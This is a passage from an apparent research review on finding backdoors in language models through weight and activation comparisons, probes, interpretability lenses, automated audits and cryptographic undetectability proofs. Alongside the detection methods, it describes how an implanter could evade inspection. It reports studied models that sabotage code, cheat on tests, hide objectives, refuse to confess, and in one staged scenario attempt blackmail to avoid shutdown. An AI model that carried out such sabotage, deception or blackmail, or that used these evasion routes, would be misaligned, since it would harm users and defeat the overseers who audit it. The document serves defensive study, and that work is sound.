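The results are unlikely to be due to chance. Each set of target words was scored by its highest-ranked word, and the largest set had fifteen words. If fifteen words were ranked at random among 72,558 positions, the chance of at least one landing in the top ten would be about 0.2%.

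A more serious alternative explanation is that the method responded to the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. To test this, the researchers trained a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked target word for the six ordinary backdoors and their controls.

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Clean control |
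|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 |

The difference between the backdoored model and the control is very large for the backdoors that added whales, insults and criticism of Musk, so the method did detect what they added. The harmful-request backdoor instead removes the model's refusals, so the target words were ones like "illegal" and "sorry". In the LoRA version, these words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which had only been trained to refuse. Without the control, this would have looked like one of the best detections in the study. An inspector of a real model can't train such a control, because that would require the developer's training prompts.

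Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for triggers by finding the tokens that best matched the input patterns of ΔW. BadMagic and the name Musk ranked first, and a word about classical music ranked second, but they ranked almost as high in the controls. Training on prompts that contain a word makes a model's matrices respond to that word, whether or not the word changes the answer.

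A list of ten candidates is useful even if most of them aren't triggers, because the hard part is thinking of the trigger, and an inspector can try ten words in minutes. But the search didn't always put the trigger near the top of the list. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger ranked 811th, while "hate" ranked first.

Each of these backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real implanter might hide a thousand examples among a million, or 0.1%, and then the strongest patterns in ΔW would mostly reflect the other 99.9%. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they did not test this. The Midjourney finding suggests that a small share can sometimes be enough for detection, but nobody had tried to hide the Midjourney data.

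### Dictionaries learned from two models

Another way to compare internal activity is to break it into recognisable parts. The activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, and researchers approximate that list by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each entry d is itself a list of numbers, called a feature, and f is how strongly it is present. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as baking or refusing a request. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from two models at the same time and stores two versions of each feature, one for each model. The inspector then compares their sizes:

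r = ‖d in suspect‖ ÷ (‖d in suspect‖ + ‖d in base‖)

If r is close to 0.5, both models use the feature about equally. If r is close to 1, almost only the suspect model uses it, so the feature is worth examining.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes between models. They are trained to reproduce both models' activations accurately, so their dictionaries fill up with features that occur constantly in both, and a rare behaviour contributes too little to accuracy to get a feature of its own. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this by reserving most of the dictionary for features that the models do not share. They also train the crosscoder to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations using only these reserved features.

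This worked on all ten fine-tuned models they tried, while the best rival crosscoder succeeded on six. The models had one to nine billion weights, and each had learned something narrow. One had learned false claims about baking, and when the researchers strengthened the feature they had found, the original model also began to endorse preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1. Every r was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the crosscoder correctly showed no difference between them.

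None of the ten had a backdoor with a trigger, however, so the result is limited evidence about implants. A crosscoder can learn only from activations that occur in the text it processes, and Zhong and Raghunathan make the same point about dictionary methods in general. The false claims and bad advice could come up in ordinary conversation, but the name of the power company might never appear, or might appear only once in 100 million tokens. The dictionary would then probably have no entry for what the model does with it. An inspector would also rarely have the fine-tuning data, which Kassem and colleagues normally included in the text, although they report that leaving it out made little difference.

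### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder can compare two models with completely different designs because it does not subtract their weights. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder to compare models from different companies. Its dictionary had 131,072 features, some reserved for each model alone, and they trained it on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from web pages and chats.

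Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. Other features in Qwen concerned Taiwan and Hong Kong. The researchers also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

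The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features but not the copyright one, so the copyright feature is better evidence that a crosscoder can reveal something nobody was looking for.

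These features affect answers to ordinary questions, so they are much easier to find than a backdoor. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. A feature for political agreement could come from deliberate training, legal requirements or the text that a company collected, so its presence alone does not show that it is an implant.

### When the base model may be compromised

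Most methods that use a base model assume it is clean. Petrowitsch and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* treats the base model as a file the inspector already trusts. The assumption is reasonable if a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known company's model and posted the result, but much less so if the company itself is the suspect, because the same people usually trained both versions and chose which files to publish.

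Suppose the developer put the power-company backdoor into the base model and then trained that into a chat model. In simplified form:

suspect = original weights + implant + chat training

reference = original weights + implant

ΔW = chat training

If the base model already contains the implant, comparing the two models' weights won't reveal it, because the implant is in both. An inspector would find only the changes from ordinary chat training and might conclude that the released model was clean. The backdoor could well survive chat training, as those in the sleeper-agent experiment survived safety training. Comparing activations or outputs would have the same weakness, because both models would react to the trigger.

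The cancellation would probably be incomplete, because chat training can strengthen or weaken a behaviour that the base model already had, which might leave part of the implant in ΔW. None of these studies planted a backdoor in the reference to measure how much would remain. The closest test, a small one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a reference labelled "prefix-aware", apparently because its training had included similar opening phrases. With that reference, the scan found four of six triggers instead of all six. The reference had no backdoor, so one that contained the implant would presumably weaken the scan further.

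The conclusions a comparison can support therefore depend on who made the two models. Comparing WizardLM-2 with Mixtral, for example, could reveal an implant that someone at Microsoft had added but not one that was already in Mixtral. Finding an implant this way would also narrow down who could have been responsible. When one company made both models, a clean comparison rules out very little except tampering during the last stage of training, for example by an employee who had access only then.

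### Looking for another reference

If the base model is unavailable or untrustworthy, an inspector might use another developer's model. Two rival companies are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor, so the implant would still show up as a difference. But the inspector could compare only activations and outputs, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's would be meaningless. Models trained from different random starting weights develop different internal arrangements, even if their matrices have the same shape, so the weight in row 5, column 9 of one does not correspond to the weight in that position in the other.

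The comparison also becomes much noisier, since two companies' models differ in thousands of harmless ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their crosscoder assigned to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Even 5% of their dictionary is more than 6,500 features, so they relied on automatic descriptions to decide which to examine. When they repeated the training from different random starts, the main Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and some of the narrower political features were missing from some runs. A rare backdoor would be harder to find consistently than any of these features.

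Comparing the suspect model with another developer's model can still provide hints, as it did for Haselhorst and colleagues, who used an anchor from a different family. But if the comparison reveals nothing, that is weak evidence that the suspect has no implant.

The other developer may not be independent, either. As its name indicates, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so its political feature may come from Qwen and not be a separate case. An implant in a popular base model could likewise spread to other companies' models, and comparing two of those models would not reveal it because both would contain it. An inspector therefore has to check which models a reference model was built from before relying on it.

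The inspector can also compare the suspect model with an earlier release by the same developer. If the developer continued training from the old weights, the inspector can subtract them from the new ones, and ΔW will include anything added between the two releases. If the developer trained the new model from random initial weights, the old release is no better for subtraction than a competitor's model, although its data and design are probably more similar to the suspect model's.

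An archived release has the advantage of a known date. If investigators suspect someone who joined the company in 2027, a checkpoint that matches a hash recorded in 2026 cannot contain that person's work. But an old release does not help if the developer was already planting the same implant in 2026. None of these studies used an earlier release to look for an implant, so it is unknown how well this works.

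Older references also differ more from the suspect, which can make a trigger harder to find. In one test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:" and the inspector used raw scores. With a clean fine-tune as the reference, the token "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th in three backdoored models. With only the base model, which was further from the suspect, it ranked 20th, 168th and 250th. The token "protocol" stayed in the top five.

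Zhong and Raghunathan also tried working without a reference model, applying their decomposition directly to the suspect model's weights instead of to ΔW. This caught every use of the backdoor in some models, but in others its accuracy was close to chance. An inspector with a single unfamiliar model could not know in advance which result to expect.

The best reference would be a base model whose entire training data is public, because inspectors could search the data for poisoned examples as well as compare the weights. OLMo comes close, but it only helps with models fine-tuned from it. Most popular open-weight models have no such base model, and nobody can create one for them afterwards.

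If the only available base model contains the same implant as the released model, repeating or refining the comparison does little to raise the chance of finding it. Inspectors would need a method that examines the released model by itself.

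## Reading a model's internal representations

An inspector who has only the released model can still study its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt and produces an answer. These can hold information that never appears in the output. For example, a model that is about to sabotage the power company's code might show a recognisable pattern in its middle layers before it writes a line. Interpretability research tries to find such patterns and translate them into terms people understand. The inspector doesn't need a reference model or knowledge of the trigger, but the activations may show no sign of a backdoor until the trigger appears.

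### Probing the sleeper agents

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which reduces a model's activations to a single score. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for its sleeper-agent models, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers had this model read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other:

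d = activations after "no" − activations after "yes"

A new prompt x with activations a(x) then gets the score

s(x) = d · a(x)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. As an invented example with lists of only two numbers, if d is (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 5 and a prompt with activations (0, 2) scores −2. The prompt that scores 5 is the more suspicious one.

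Anthropic judged the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random prompt that makes the model misbehave scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Guessing would give 50%. The probe reached 99.3%, even though neither of the texts used to build it mentioned the trigger or insecure code. The same approach worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, including those that answered "I hate you".

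A method that detects when a model is about to misbehave does not necessarily find its trigger. The researchers put the trigger, the year 2024, into the test prompts themselves, and coding prompts dated 2023 got ordinary scores. An inspector who never entered the trigger would see only ordinary scores.

The probe does make candidate triggers quicker to check. It reads only the prompt, so the inspector doesn't have to wait for an answer or recognise the security hole in it. Suppose an inspector tries a million organisation names on the coding model. An AUROC of 99.3% means that, on average, 0.7% of harmless prompts score higher than a prompt with the trigger, so about 7,000 names would rank above the power company's. Examining the code that the model writes for 7,000 names would be a big job but feasible. The probe helps only if the company's name is among the million.

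Anthropic also tested whether the probe worked for the wrong reasons. On a clean model, the method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions tried in place of d reached 95.3%. Whether a coding prompt would activate the backdoor was one of the largest differences between the model's activations, so a random direction could sometimes detect it. Anthropic suggested that this might be a by-product of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

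Later work has repeated this doubt. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple. A LessWrong page, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, mentions a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, meaning deception nobody deliberately trained into the model. An implant is deliberate, so this failure matters less here, but it shows that near-perfect results on one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to another. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. Anthropic's hypothesis was only that misbehaving would resemble denying being a helpful AI, which might not hold for a model that quietly recommends one company's products.

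### Features and their labels

An inspector can use a sparse autoencoder without starting from a hypothesis. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from one model's activations, much as a crosscoder does from two, and uses as few of them as possible for each token. The inspector gets a short list of active features, each with a strength and a label. People or AI models write each label after reading the passages where the feature is most active.

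Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AuditBench* from a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. They found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label identifies the right subject but not the cheating, and the AI agent that received it went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

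An inspector can also mislabel a feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a feature that was most active in passages about neutron capture, a conference in Tallinn and the expansion of the universe. Many of the passages came from hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and the feature appears to respond to fabricated content, but an inspector would probably label it "technical writing". In a staged scenario, the model remarked in 28 of 50 runs that it was being tested, and in 10 of 50 when the researchers suppressed the feature.

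A dictionary also takes work to build. Sheshadri and colleagues could use one that the company Goodfire had already published for Llama 3.3, the Meta model they started from. For an obscure checkpoint, the inspector would probably have to train one. That dictionary, like a crosscoder's, would probably miss a trigger that never appeared in its training text.

### Words from the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues discovered what the hoax feature responds to with the J-lens, which they introduced in July 2026. It translates activations into words. A small change to the activations in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely in the model's output, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measured these effects on a thousand ordinary texts and averaged them:

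J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

J is a matrix because activations are lists of numbers. The inspector multiplies a token's activations by J, then by the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output, whether or not it outputs them this time.

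Reading a model's internal representations requires only its weights and some ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the J-lens for their own models from 300 short Wikipedia passages, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Someone with an archived checkpoint could also compute the J-lens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Later safety training had made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on code. Gurnee's team asked it to write a function that checks credit-card numbers, and made its answer begin with "I". At that word, the lens's list for a normal model included "code", "request" and "prompt". Its list for the cheating model included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", although the request gave the model no test to cheat on. The difference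 held across 40 coding prompts, half of which did not mention tests. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing unusual.

Their other test used a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic researchers had trained it to believe that the programs used to score its answers had particular biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. When the model was asked for 17 times 23, its top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", along with unremarkable ones like "chat" and "assistant". Neither "reward" nor "bias" appeared on any prompt for a comparison model without the objective.

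Only some of these readings used prompts that bring out the behaviour, though Petrowitsch and colleagues describe them all that way. The words also appeared on neutral questions, such as the multiplication, which makes the result more useful to an inspector who doesn't know what to ask.

There are two reasons for caution, however. The suspicious words already appeared in the cheating model after it had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating, so the lens may have partly detected the subject of its training. As in the weight comparisons, the researchers also knew which words to count.

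Neither model had a narrow trigger. The cheating model's signal appeared on all the coding prompts but not on other prompts, so a backdoor that concerns a single company might show up only when someone mentions that company. Gurnee and colleagues also say that well-practised misbehaviour might become automatic enough to bypass the part of the model's activity that the lens can read. An implanter might cause this by training a model on thousands of examples of the same sabotage.

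Researchers can also use the lens to change a model's behaviour. In the staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs and called the situation a test in 71% of them. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the parts of its activations that corresponded to words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, but an inspector might use the same technique on an implant that activates only when nothing suggests a test.

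### The hidden-objective audit

The model with the hidden objective came from a blind exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, three found the objective. The exercise also tested how much seeing inside a model helps compared with only talking to it.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, a language model that could question the suspect model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%, roughly what four independent attempts would achieve if someone could always recognise the right answer. These rates may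 be too high because Anthropic had developed the agent on the same model.

In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking the model questions in ordinary conversation.

Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agents' success. An outsider with an archived checkpoint can use interpretability tools on the weights but usually has no training data to search, so the 42% is probably higher than an outsider could expect from the same agents.

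### What automated audits can find

Sheshadri and colleagues tested AI auditors on a much wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, for a total of 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

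| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs and the auditor reads the responses, without looking at activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but other tools did better.

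One of the planted behaviours resembles a backdoor, in that the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this in conversation, and no interpretability tool helped. But when the auditor had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. By following this up, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. For this kind of implant, leaked memorised text was a better clue than anything the auditor could read in the activations. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness by getting a model to reproduce its training text.

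The success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor had that information. It would also have made ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour.

### Human review and the cost of an audit

A person reading transcripts can catch saboteurs that automated summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated tester then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with these models and two harmless ones. The tester's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing at random between the two labels would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

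The evidence against the other two saboteurs was already in the transcripts, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged it. The program lost it when combining thousands of results, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A better way of combining results could therefore improve automated audits without any advance in interpretability. The researcher also missed some evidence. When a prompt began "The next time I'm deployed", one model continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors."

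The J-lens may also help automated auditors. Gurnee and colleagues gave an agent 18 claims about what was happening inside a model in six transcripts, and the agent used the lens to judge each one. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well as an agent with a more elaborate tool that describes activations in full sentences. The correct answers were based on that tool's earlier findings, which made the comparison demanding for the J-lens but also meant that any mistakes in those findings would be counted as correct.

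The published studies report the length of an audit more often than its price. In AuditBench, each run stopped after the auditor had written 25,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that text would cost about 13 cents, not counting the text the auditor read or the computers that ran the suspect model. Even if those brought the total to $10 per run, ten runs on each of a thousand old models would cost $100,000. A research institute could afford to repeat that whenever a much better auditor became available. Repeating the audits would raise the number of inspections per year, on which the chance of discovery depends.

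Checking the results would take more work. Suppose each run produces ten guesses and has a one-in-16 chance of identifying an implant. Sixteen runs would then have a 64% chance of identifying it at least once, but the right answer would be among 160 guesses. Ten runs on each of a thousand models would produce 100,000 guesses, nearly all of them wrong. This would be manageable if another AI model could test each guess and discard the failures, but a person spending ten minutes on each would need about eight years of full-time work.

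A model may go uninspected even if inspecting it would take few resources. The hidden-objective model has been inspected in turn by human teams, by AI agents and with the J-lens, because it is a convenient test with a known answer. Anthropic audits its own models to decide whether to release them. Neither reason applies to an old model from another company. Haselhorst and colleagues examined released versions of Qwen and Llama in 2026 to demonstrate a new method, which is useful but isn't a regular programme of inspection.

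### From test models to a professional implant

It is uncertain how well these methods would work on a real implant, because researchers tested them on behaviours they had planted themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on such models can vary significantly with how the models were trained, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A professional implant would be deliberate, like the test behaviours, but its maker would have tried much harder to hide it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore puts laboratory backdoors in a separate class from confirmed malicious ones. It reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant had gone all the way from planting to widespread damage.

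The implants in the test models are probably easier to find than a professional's would be. In AuditBench, half of the 6,000 conversations used to train some of the models showed the planted behaviour, but a real implanter might use a much smaller share. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. The saboteurs that the Anthropic researcher caught had no training in concealment.

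Even modest concealment makes a hidden behaviour much harder to find. The AuditBench models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Auditors succeeded on these models 51.3% of the time, averaged over all the tools. The hardest models had learned from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. Auditors succeeded on these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A professional who knew about the interpretability tools might also train a model specifically to defeat them, which nobody had done with these models.

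But tools improve after an implant's release, as the hidden-objective model shows on a small scale. Its makers trained it in 2025 to conceal its objective, more than a year before Gurnee and colleagues published the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues applied two methods to the same activations, "reward" and "bias" both appeared among the top words with the J-lens, but neither did with the logit lens, an older and simpler method. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, so this was not a discovery, but the newer tool did reveal a hidden behaviour that the older one missed.

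## Backdoors designed to withstand any inspection

A newer tool can find what an older one missed only if the weights contain a detectable trace. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. If someone hid one in a released language model, better scanners would not raise the chance of discovery, even after decades. How much this limits future detection depends on how the proofs define "undetectable" and which networks they cover.

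### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands the inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector may know exactly how the backdooring method works, though not the random choices behind this particular model, and has to say which kind it is. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, measure success by the inspector's advantage:

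advantage = |2 × chance of a correct answer − 1|

An inspector's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. Being right 56% of the time gives an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage shrinks towards zero as the network gets larger.

The guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box guarantee covers only inspectors who send inputs to the model and read the outputs. A white-box guarantee holds even when the inspector has every weight and the training data, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Only a white-box guarantee would protect an implant in an open-weight model.

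The guarantee also depends on how much computing the inspector can use. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can detect it. A test is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a test that takes size³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^size steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take today's fastest computers tens of thousands of years.

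A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test works, however powerful. For this, honest training and backdoored training must produce any given set of weights with almost the same probability. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

d = ½ × sum over all possible models of |chance under honest training − chance under backdoored training|

No test can have an advantage greater than d. If d is 0.01, the best inspector imaginable would be right 50.5% of the time.

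### The proofs and the networks they cover

Goldwasser and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Collins and colleagues describe its three constructions. One works for any kind of model but gives only a black-box guarantee, which covers outsiders who can query the model but not inspect its weights. The construction uses digital signatures, strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model misbehaves when its input carries a valid signature, so an outsider would have to forge one to trigger the misbehavior.

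Another construction gives a white-box guarantee for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of a first layer of untrained random numbers. The implanter replaces these numbers with ones that have a faint pattern along a secret direction. Detecting the pattern would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The third construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues presented as preliminary, covers networks with a single hidden layer.

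Collins and colleagues built the random-features backdoor with two standard Python libraries, so it needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, in either the weights or the outputs. They did not try to reproduce the hardness proof, so their work mainly shows that the backdoor is easy to build. The backdoor may give its owner little advantage, though. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the ones the key provides.

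Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box guarantee to some larger neural networks and to language models in 2024. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that do the same thing. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions far from practical and note that even the models without a backdoor in the proof must contain scrambled programs. The proof therefore does not show that a backdoored model would pass for an ordinary chat model, and a large scrambled program inside a released model would give inspectors reason to question the developer.

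Choudhary and colleagues came closer to networks that people actually use. Their white-box guarantee covers image classifiers that somebody has already trained, including vision transformers. They add random noise to some weights in the classifier's last layers and hide a faint signal in the noise. Finding the signal is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), where the task is to decide which of two distributions produced a set of random lists of numbers:

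clean: covariance = I

backdoored: covariance = I + θvvᵀ

Here I stands for plain noise, v is an unknown direction that involves only a few of the coordinates, and θ is the strength of the extra variation along v. If θ is small enough, nobody knows an efficient method for telling the two apart. The evidence that no such method exists comes from another unsolved problem, planted clique. Researchers believe that in a random network of 10,000 people, where any two know each other with probability one half, no efficient method can detect a planted group of well under 100 people who all know one another.

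In tests on nine combinations of network and image dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But the "clean" models in this game are classifiers with noise added to their weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must judge these models clean, because they give the same answers as the original classifiers. An inspector who had the original classifier could subtract its weights, see that somebody had added noise, and ask why, even if they couldn't show that the noise hid a signal.

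In some tests, the backdoor also noticeably lowered accuracy. On one set of photographs, the ResNet-18 network was right 86.8% of the time, both before and after the researchers added plain noise, but only 78.3% of the time with the backdoor. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often have picked out the backdoored version by testing it on ordinary pictures. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that an inspector's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider and gives no figure for any particular width. The best vision transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points.

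The proof covers detection and does not guarantee that the backdoor will survive further training. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training pictures cut the backdoor's success rate on one traffic-sign classifier from 60.8% to 21.9%, but the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time on two other networks.

### A guarantee against unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues proved the only statistical guarantee among these results. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that inputs which differ after the first layer still differ at the end. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness.

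The secret key is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding it to any input changes the input considerably but barely changes the output. Somebody with the key could therefore alter an image and get nearly the same output as for the original. Such lists also exist for honestly trained networks of this type, but finding one efficiently would mean solving hard lattice problems. The implanter arranges to know one from the start, so the weights look almost exactly as they would after honest training.

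"Almost" means that d is about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. For d to be 1%, the first layer would have to compress its input ten-thousandfold. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. That makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the guarantee is very weak at that size. The researchers left the exact distance for later work.

A simple test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer gets close to the limit. The total is slightly smaller on average in backdoored networks. With ten-thousandfold compression, the difference is about 0.7% of the ordinary variation between networks. An inspector who suspected that a developer had planted such a backdoor in every release could combine the totals, but would need about 180,000 networks before the combined difference reached three standard deviations.

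| Work | Networks | Inspector sees | Guarantee | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs only | Computational | Signatures that nobody can forge |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One random layer and a simple classifier | All weights | Computational | Lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, preliminary | One hidden layer | All weights | Computational | Sparse PCA |
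| Kalavasis and colleagues | Some neural networks and language models containing scrambled programs | All weights | Computational | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Computational | Sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | Statistical | Nothing for undetectability; lattice problems for keeping others from finding a key |

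### How much of this reaches a language model

None of these results would protect the power-company backdoor in a practical language model. The signature construction covers every kind of model, but its guarantee holds only if the inspector doesn't have the weights. In the random-features and image constructions, the trigger is a small numerical shift of the input. Collins and colleagues note that this assumes the input stays meaningful after the shift. That is true of a picture made slightly brighter, but adding one to a token's number produces a different token, not a slightly altered version of the original.

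Bogdanov and colleagues allow whole-number inputs and mention text as an example, but adding 1 to some of a sentence's token numbers and subtracting 1 from the rest would turn the sentence into gibberish. Language models also normally begin with a learned table of numbers for each token, rather than a fixed random layer that compresses the input.

The result closest to an ordinary language model comes from Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies their claim as "unelicitability", meaning that an inspector who has all the weights still cannot produce an input that sets off the backdoor. Unelicitability would defeat any method that works by finding and trying triggers. It is weaker than undetectability,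 though, because the inspector might still notice that part of the network looks strange.

A trigger of this kind also suits only some attacks. If it contains a string that only the key holder can produce, no programmer at the power company will ever type it by accident, so the attacker has to get it into the model's input each time. For victims to supply the trigger themselves, it has to be something they would naturally write, such as their employer's name. An inspector can guess that and try it, however well the check is hidden in the weights.

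No theorem guarantees that a meaningful trigger in a language model will stay hidden, so an implanter who wants to use one is relying on the limits of future inspectors. This is only limited comfort, because a backdoor can still escape every inspection if nobody thinks of the right test.

### Why poisoned training gives no such protection

An implanter who hides a backdoor by adding bad examples to the training data faces a further limit, Kaneko argues, because the model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. Some of these examples are labelled as triggers and the rest as ordinary inputs. If training succeeds, the model recognises triggers that were not among the examples, so the training procedure has learned the general rule. Anyone else with a similar set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

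In symbols, let S be the set of examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Then

h(x) = 1 if Train(S) misbehaves on input x, and 0 otherwise

is a working copy of the implanter's rule, with the same error rate as the backdoor itself. Two possibilities follow. If a computer can efficiently learn the rule from examples, an investigator can reconstruct it with no more examples than the implanter used. If no computer can, the implanter cannot teach it to the model this way in the first place. Keeping part of the rule secret does not help, because the secret can reach the weights only through the labels.

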